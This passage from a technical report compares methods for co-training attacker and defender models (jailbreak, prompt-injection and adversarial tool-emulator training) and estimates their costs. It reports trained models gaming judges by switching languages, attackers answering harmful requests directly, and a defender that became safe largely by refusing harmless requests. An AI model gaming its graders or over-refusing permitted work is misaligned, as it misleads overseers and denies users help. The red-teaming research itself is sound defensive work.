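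Suppose the emulator finds a third fault, returning the record of another order. Retrying succeeds against this fault 20% of the time and cross-checking 50%, so the 40/60 mix succeeds only 38% of the time. Until someone adds a policy that handles the new fault, the best mix retries 12.5% of the time and has a worst-case success rate of about 46%.

Sygkounas and colleagues report that this calculation was essential to prevent forgetting, which occurred when they kept only the latest policy. Their policies are short programs, so storing many of them is easy, but for a language-model agent each stored policy would normally be another set of weights. The mix also protects only against the stored environments. Because the environment writer is meant to make the policies fail, the method needs separate checks that each maze has a solution.

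### When one side gets too far ahead

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in jailbreak training, the defender tends to dominate early if both sides start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first. *MAGIC* (2026) similarly fine-tunes the attacker on a pool of attacks before the two sides take turns learning. Half of its reinforcement-learning data is harmless requests, so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

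The attacker can also win too easily. Paulus and colleagues argue that this happens when the attacker's reward is just the reverse of the defender's, because an attack that makes the defender write gibberish then counts as a success. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead succeeds when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Similarly, the refund emulator could be rewarded only when the agent pays a refund it shouldn't or refuses one it should pay, and not when the run breaks down.

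In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to keep training focused on tasks the agent can learn from. Their attacker is close to a full tool emulator because it writes the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool responses. However, it writes them before the run begins. It can use six kinds of attack, including injections, jailbreaks and misinformation. The defender is an agent that attempts each task several times.

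The defender earns +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for meeting the legitimate part of the request. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average. Each task then gets a weight

w = 1 + λ × (s − average s) / (largest distance of any s from the average)

Here s is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on that task. The average covers all tasks written from the same starting instructions, and λ sets the strength of the weighting. The weight multiplies the GRPO advantages of both sides.

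The table illustrates this with the three faults from the earlier reward comparison, which have success rates of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The agent's reward is 1 or 0, the emulator's reward is the negative of the agent's success rate, and λ = 0.5.

| Fault | s | Weight | Emulator's advantage | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False record | 0 | 0.50 | +1.27 | +0.63 |
| Outdated record | 0.5 | 1.44 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
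| Brief timeout | 0.3 | 1.06 | −1.18 | −1.25 |

The weighting halves the push towards the false record but doesn't reverse it, because the weights scale an advantage without changing its sign. A developer who used this method for a tool emulator would still need a validity check or a different reward.

The training data cover 50 scenarios and about 7,000 tools. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker and agent both improved during co-training, that the agent became more robust while keeping its general abilities, and that the attacker's progress carried over to much larger models. The argument for the weighting itself is still mainly theoretical.

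### One model or two?

Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses a single model for both roles. The model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers it as the defender, and neither role has access to the other's reasoning. Because the two roles are rewarded for opposite outcomes, the training normalises their advantages separately. Sharing one set of weights saves memory, and any improvement in the defender immediately gives the attacker a harder opponent.

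Liu and colleagues also prove that at the game's equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. The proof relies on the defender always being able to earn zero by refusing. It does not show that training reaches the equilibrium, and an agent facing an adversarial tool emulator may have no such fallback. For example, if no agent can detect a false record, the refund agent can stay safe only by refusing refunds it should pay.

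Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender should be separate models. In their view, a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also warn that the two objectives can interfere with each other, for instance by making the attacker reluctant to write attacks. The safety argument is much weaker for tool emulators, because the ability to write an outdated order record doesn't make a refund agent dangerous, but interference could still be a problem.

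Separate models seem to do better in the comparison. For each kind of training, the table shows the success rate of jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B (lower is better) and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Training | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 |
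| Self-RedTeam, shared weights | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame with GRPO, separate weights | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 93.6 |
| AdvGame with preferences, separate weights | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 |

The last row differs from Self-RedTeam in much more than the weights. Its judge picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one alone. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output.

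AdvGame with GRPO is the closer comparison to Self-RedTeam, although their attacker rewards also differ. It outperforms Self-RedTeam by a large margin on WildJailbreak but by only 1.9 points on HarmBench and 4.6 on DAN. Most of the improvement on HarmBench and DAN therefore came from the preference method, and separate weights may explain only part of the rest.

Preference training also left the defender vulnerable to some attacks when Paulus and colleagues repeated it with Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but that of DAN's human-written jailbreaks fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. An agent fitted to its opponent's usual attacks would show the same pattern.

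### Is GRPO too unstable for co-training?

In Paulus and colleagues' experiments, both sides' rewards fluctuated strongly under GRPO, and the defender ended up less robust than when trained on preferences. GRPO failed differently on Llama, where the model became safe largely by refusing requests. Only 1.5% of WildJailbreak attacks still worked, but the model answered just 45.6% of harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training.

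Bullwinkel and colleagues then successfully trained an attacker and a defender against each other with GRPO. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains the attacker first, then alternates between the two every ten steps, and normalises each reward score separately. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed one part at a time and trained each version three times for 300 steps. The table shows the average jailbreak success rates against the final defender, with standard deviations.

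| Version | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Rewards not normalised separately | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

Every version trained stably, including the one that switched sides at every step and the one with an untrained attacker. So neither longer turns nor a trained attacker is necessary for stability on its own, though removing both might have made a difference. Removing parts did affect the defender's robustness and, in two versions, how much it varied from run to run.

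The two papers also use different standards for stability. Bullwinkel and colleagues call their runs stable because the defender stayed helpful on harmless prompts throughout. Paulus and colleagues were concerned about fluctuating rewards, and AdvGRPO's rewards fluctuated too. By Bullwinkel and colleagues' standard, the 16.9-point spread between runs with an untrained attacker doesn't count as instability, but a developer who can do only one run might say it does.

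The final scores are hard to compare directly because the two papers measured different WildJailbreak success rates for the original Qwen2.5-7B (85.9% and 69.6%). In relative terms, AdvGRPO with a 7B attacker cut the rate by 63%, AdvGame with GRPO by 68%, and AdvGame with preferences by 88%. The supposedly unstable GRPO runs did about as well as the stable ones on this test.

AdvGame's preference method generates text with a moving average of each model's recent weights instead of the newest weights, so neither side reacts to every small change in the other. Without the averaging, the method's success rates rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak, both worse than with GRPO. But averaging made GRPO worse. When Paulus and colleagues added it, GRPO's HarmBench rate rose from 14.9% to 33.6%. GRPO seems to need text generated by the model it is updating.

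GRPO can therefore work for co-training, and Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning or rewards might have improved their results. It remains unclear why their runs fluctuated so much, since the two methods also used different judges, rewards and training schedules. Someone who co-trains a tool emulator with GRPO could reasonably start with AdvGRPO's method, but should run it several times and check that the agent still approves valid refunds.

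### An opponent that stands still

A prompted emulator with a fixed mix of faults can't start the cycle in the spare-call game, because it doesn't react to the agent. If it sends timeouts 80% of the time, the agent learns to retry and keeps doing so. But the emulator can't respond to the agent's weakness on outdated data by sending more of it, so training does little to correct that weakness. As the agent gets better at retrying, most runs succeed and it learns little more from them.

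Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a chat model on a fixed set of jailbreaks. It quickly learned to resist nearly all of them, but 51.4% of WildJailbreak attacks still worked on the finished 14B model, compared with 27.2% after co-training. When they also trained both versions on ordinary conversations, the gap narrowed to 50.5% versus 37.2%, and the two versions did equally well on DAN.

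A defender can learn a fixed set of attacks more easily than the attacks of a prompted model that keeps writing new ones. Paulus and colleagues tested an attacker closer to a prompted adversary, which learned to produce the right output format but not to attack better. Replacing the co-trained attacker with this one raised the defender's WildJailbreak rate from 8.5% to 16.6% and its DAN rate from 10.3% to 15.0%, but its HarmBench rate only from 4.7% to 5.1%. A defender can therefore still learn a great deal from an attacker that doesn't improve.

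A program can choose the faults on which the agent currently fails more often. But if it always switches to the most damaging fault, the cycle returns, because the program then chooses the same best responses as a trained emulator.

Setting a minimum share for each fault would limit the swings in success rate. If timeouts and outdated data must each make up at least 25% of the faults, the success rates in the four steps become 75%, 45%, 70% and 50%, instead of 90%, 30%, 80% and 40%. The agent would also keep practising on both faults, even when the program produces one more often.

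## What does each approach cost?

Both kinds of emulator cost money each time they answer a call, but a trained emulator also needs many agent runs before anyone can use it.

### The price of a prompted response

For N tool calls, the cost of a prompted emulator is

N × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

Suppose the refund emulator reads 2,000 tokens per call (the tool's specification, the history and the order) and writes a 300-token response. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, a large model, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. It lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, at $0.10 and $0.50 per million for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Each call therefore costs 2.8 cents with Fable 5.2 and 0.035 cents with Haiku 5.5, so 100,000 calls cost $2,800 with Fable 5.2 and $35 with Haiku 5.5.

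OpenAI's prices are similar. Its *Flagship models* lists the same $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI has listed its small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

Discounts can make the large model cheaper. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are instructions that never change, the developer can have the provider store them and pay $0.20 per million tokens to reuse them. That reduces the cost of a Fable 5.2 response to about 1.6 cents. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, but this discount suits grading finished runs better than emulating tools, because an agent needs the tool's response before it can continue.

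### The price of training

In each training update, the developer saves the agent's run at S tool calls, samples K candidate responses for each, and continues the agent M times from each response. The update costs

S × K × M × (agent cost + judging cost) + S × K × emulator cost + gradient computation

The agent and judging costs are per continuation, and the emulator cost is per response.

For example, 64 saved states with 8 candidates per state and 4 continuations per candidate require 2,048 continuations per update. If each continuation is 5,000 tokens long, the agent processes about 10 million tokens per update and about 1 billion over 100 updates.

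The next table gives the estimated total cost if the agent, the judge and the emulator are all small models priced like Haiku 5.5. The token counts are assumptions, and so is the cost of the gradient computation, which is set at three times the cost of reading the same tokens.

| Item | Number in 100 updates | Tokens each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent continuations | 204,800 | 4,000 read, 1,000 written | $184 |
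| Judge's verdicts | 204,800 | 5,000 read, 100 written | $113 |
| Emulator's responses | 51,200 | 2,000 read, 300 written | $18 |
| Gradient computation | 100 | 1.2 million | $35 |
| Total | | | $350 |

Running the agent and judging its runs make up 85% of the bill, and the emulator's work is cheap. The first place to save money is therefore the number of continuations. Using one per response instead of four would cut the total to about $128 but make each reward noisier. A program that compares the agent's refunds with the true order could replace the judge at almost no cost.

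The choice of agent affects the cost far more. If the agent costs as much as Fable 5.2, its continuations cost $14,746 instead of $184. Stored prompts also lower this cost, because the 32 continuations from a saved state start with the same history. If that history accounts for 3,000 of the 4,000 tokens read, the agent's bill falls to about $10,100. Long runs raise the bill, because an agent that rereads a growing history at every step could easily process 50,000 tokens per continuation, ten times the assumed number.

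### Budgets in published experiments

Jailbreak experiments need much less compute, because the target writes only one reply. In Tava's first study, each run generated 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests in each of 24 updates, or 36,864 attacks in total. Attacks had at most 300 tokens and replies at most 600, so a run produced at most about 33 million tokens of attacks and replies, about a thirtieth of the illustrative total. Each job ran on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

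Much of that output contributed nothing to training. Only 39% of the groups gave a learning signal early in training, rising to 89% later. Each update also used at most 512 of its 1,536 attacks, to limit how much the attacker could change at once. Measuring diversity took another 5,824 attacks per run, equal to 16% of the training attacks.

AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject*, allows up to 260 agent runs for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It stops early if an injection succeeds without disrupting the user's task. All 260 runs take about 1.5 hours on one Titan RTX, an older workstation GPU, mostly spent waiting for the target model's replies. The full benchmark has 949 combinations, so attacking one model could take up to 246,740 agent runs and about 59 days on one GPU. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 144 combinations because of the API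 cost.

Training the attacker takes extra computation but saves few agent runs when the target agent is easy to fool. On the benchmark's banking tasks, the attacker with frozen weights succeeded in 88.3% of cases against GPT-4.1-nano, and the trained one in 97.7%. Against the more robust GPT-5-nano, the rates were 19.4% and 36.6%. If both versions always used all 260 runs, training would reduce the runs per success from 294 to 266 against GPT-4.1-nano, and from 1,337 to 711 against GPT-5-nano.

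GPT-Red is at the other extreme. Its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a production model. Wallace and colleagues also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would keep its general abilities. A prompted model doesn't need this extra training.

### Using the same runs to train the agent

Co-training can cost less because the agent's continuations can train both models. If the developer trains the emulator first and the agent afterwards, with 204,800 runs each, the agent processes about 2 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion if the same runs train both. The agent needs those runs and verdicts for its own training anyway, so training the emulator too adds only the cost of its responses and gradient computation, which is about $53 in the example instead of $350.

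The four continuations from each response start from the same history, so they already form a small GRPO group for training the agent. A group is useful for GRPO only if its results differ, which happens in 87.5% of groups when the agent succeeds half the time, but in only 34% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

Published methods share fewer runs between the attacker and the agent than this. Wallace and colleagues train both sides on the same final runs but discard the agent's runs on the attacker's drafts. An attacker that tries five drafts before its final version would use six agent runs, only one of which trains the agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate between the two sides, so each batch of runs trains only one of them. Tava's defender learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round, out of 3,072.

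The continuations also begin after the order lookup, so the agent doesn't practise the steps before it. The agent still needs ordinary runs without faults.

### When does a small trained emulator pay for itself?

Training can save money if a small trained emulator replaces a large prompted one. The number of calls needed to break even is

training cost / (large model's cost per call − small model's cost per call)

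With a training cost of $350, the break-even point is 350/(0.028 − 0.00035), or about 12,700 calls. The table shows how this number changes with the models used in training and the model that the emulator replaces. "Large" means a model priced at $8 and $40 per million tokens.

| Models used in training | Training cost | Calls to replace a large model | Calls to replace a mid-priced model |
|---|---|---|---|
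| Small agent, small judge | $350 | 12,700 | 52,600 |
| Small agent, large judge | $9,249 | 334,000 | 1.39 million |
| Large agent, small judge | $14,911 | 539,000 | 2.24 million |

Training a small agent could easily take more than 12,700 calls. For example, 200 steps with 16 tasks per step, eight runs per task and four tool calls per run require 102,400 calls. Those calls would cost $2,867 with the large prompted model and $386 with the small one, including its training. But with a large agent or judge, the emulator would have to serve several such projects to recover its training cost.

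When large models get cheaper, a trained emulator needs more calls to break even. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs a fifth less than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This price cut raises the break-even point from 10,100 calls to 12,700. Storing the repeated instructions raises it further, to about 22,000.

The calculation uses a small hosted model's price as a stand-in for a trained emulator's, but developers can't normally train such a model. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users. A trained emulator will probably be an open model running on the developer's own or rented GPUs, which cost money even when idle.

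It also assumes that the small emulator does the job as well as the large one. The best evidence comes from emulators of ordinary tools. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on generated examples from more than 20,000 tools. A larger model judged its responses for format, logic and consistency. On average, 89.4% passed every check, compared with 61.2% for the same model before fine-tuning and 85.8% for a prompted model with 14 billion parameters. The small model did worse than the 14B model on single calls but better at spotting incorrect calls and explaining the error.

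Ren and colleagues also trained an agent with the small model in place of a real search service. A training step took 105 seconds instead of 661, and the agent's best score was almost the same (0.418 compared with 0.424). Most of the speed-up probably came from avoiding the service's limit of 40 requests per minute, since the small model was only about twice as fast on a single response. During this training, the small model also received the correct answers, which an emulator of a new tool might not have.

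The simulator saved even more time when the real tool was slow. In one experiment, the agent rewrote GPU programs to make them faster, and the real tool had to compile and run every attempt. Replacing it with a version of the simulator fine-tuned for this job cut training time from about 17 hours to 1.5. The resulting agent matched the speed of the standard code on 5% of tasks, compared with 8% after training with the real tool.

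None of these simulators was adversarial. In the closest adversarial comparison, by contrast, the 4-billion-parameter adversaries that Hashmi and colleagues trained did much less damage than a prompted Kimi-K3. If a small prompted model is good enough, as it was for the cooperative emulator in TRUSTEE, training can't reduce the price per call, so it is worth its cost only if it produces more useful faults.

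### How often would it need retraining?

A trained emulator can become less effective when the developer changes the agent, and each full retraining restarts the break-even count. How often the emulator needs full retraining depends on how well its attacks transfer to other models.

*Learning to Inject* shows how much transfer can vary. The researchers took five injections that had worked on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models. The table compares their success rates with those of injections trained directly on each model.

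| Target | Trained on the target (%) | Transferred, banking tasks (%) | Transferred, mixed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48.0 | 7.9 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 1.7 | 55.8 |

The columns use different sets of tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The injections transferred well to GPT-4o-mini but poorly to GPT-4.1-nano. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they almost always failed in one test and succeeded more than half the time in the other, so the tasks can matter as much as the model. However, the mixed test had only eight combinations of task and goal.

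These were fixed texts. A trained emulator writes a new response for each run, so it may transfer better. In conversations, the strongest jailbreak attacker from Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded nearly as often against unfamiliar models as against the one it trained on. Its single-message counterpart succeeded 61% to 78% of the time against three unfamiliar models, compared with about 79% against the model it trained on.

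An emulator's attacks transfer less easily to a more robust agent, and the agent will become more robust if training works. When Wallace and colleagues replayed GPT-Red's attacks on models up to GPT-5.2, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models. OpenAI has kept training stronger attackers and has used them for every production model since GPT-5.2. A developer whose agent improves substantially with each release should probably budget for retraining the emulator each time, while smaller changes may not require it.

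Running the old emulator against the new agent 200 times can settle the question. In the small-model example, each run costs 0.18 cents, including the emulator's response and the verdict, so the test would cost 36 cents. It would measure the failure rate to within about 7 percentage points.

Suppose the emulator used to make the agent fail in 50% of runs, and retraining for $350 would restore that rate:

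- If the rate has fallen to 40%, each failure takes 2.5 runs instead of 2. Retraining pays for itself only after about 389,000 failures.
- If it has fallen to 10%, each failure takes ten runs. Retraining pays for itself after about 24,300 failures.

This includes only the price of collecting failures. Retraining could be worthwhile sooner if the old emulator no longer finds the agent's remaining weaknesses. Retraining could cost less than $350 if the old weights are a good starting point.

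A prompted emulator is easier to update because the developer only has to test the new agent, replace the old failure log and revise the instructions. It is also easier to adapt to a new tool, which may need only a new specification. When Ren and colleagues used their trained simulator for a document-search tool unlike any in its training data, the agent improved for about 40 steps and then collapsed. Using the simulator for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the rest avoided the collapse, but reduced the time by only about 15%.

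### Checks, judges and upkeep

Staff time can cost more than computing. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 200 emulator responses to see whether the validity check works, the review takes almost seven hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $400, more than the training bill in the small example. A prompted emulator needs this review too, but its behaviour doesn't drift between reviews unless someone changes the model or the prompt. A trained emulator may learn to exploit a gap in the check after the reviewer has approved it.

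Judge errors also do more harm in training. If the agent fails in 1% of runs and the judge wrongly reports a failure in 2% of the others, about two of every three reported failures are false. With a prompted emulator, these errors distort the agent's scores. A trained emulator is also rewarded for them, so it will produce more of whatever causes them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add fixed rules to their GPT-4.1 judge. Their attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt that would get the target to answer it, so one rule gave the attacker's prompt a score of zero if a program found signs of an answer in it, such as code blocks or numbered lists. Another rule gave the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request came from a non-Latin alphabet, because switching languages could fool the judge.

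Keeping two trained models also means storing, testing and serving two sets of weights, plus any past versions that remain in the training mix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), used by both Tava and Bullwinkel et al., reduces this burden by freezing the original model and training a small set of additional weights. Switching those off gives the reference model for the KL penalty, so the developer doesn't need another full copy in memory. If the emulator and the agent start from the same model, they can share it and keep only their additional weights separate.

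A hosted prompted model needs less upkeep, but the provider decides how long it stays available. OpenAI now lists GPT-4.1 as deprecated, meaning it plans to withdraw the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both as their judge and as the main target for their attackers. A developer who relies on a hosted emulator or judge will eventually have to choose a replacement and check whether old and new results are comparable.
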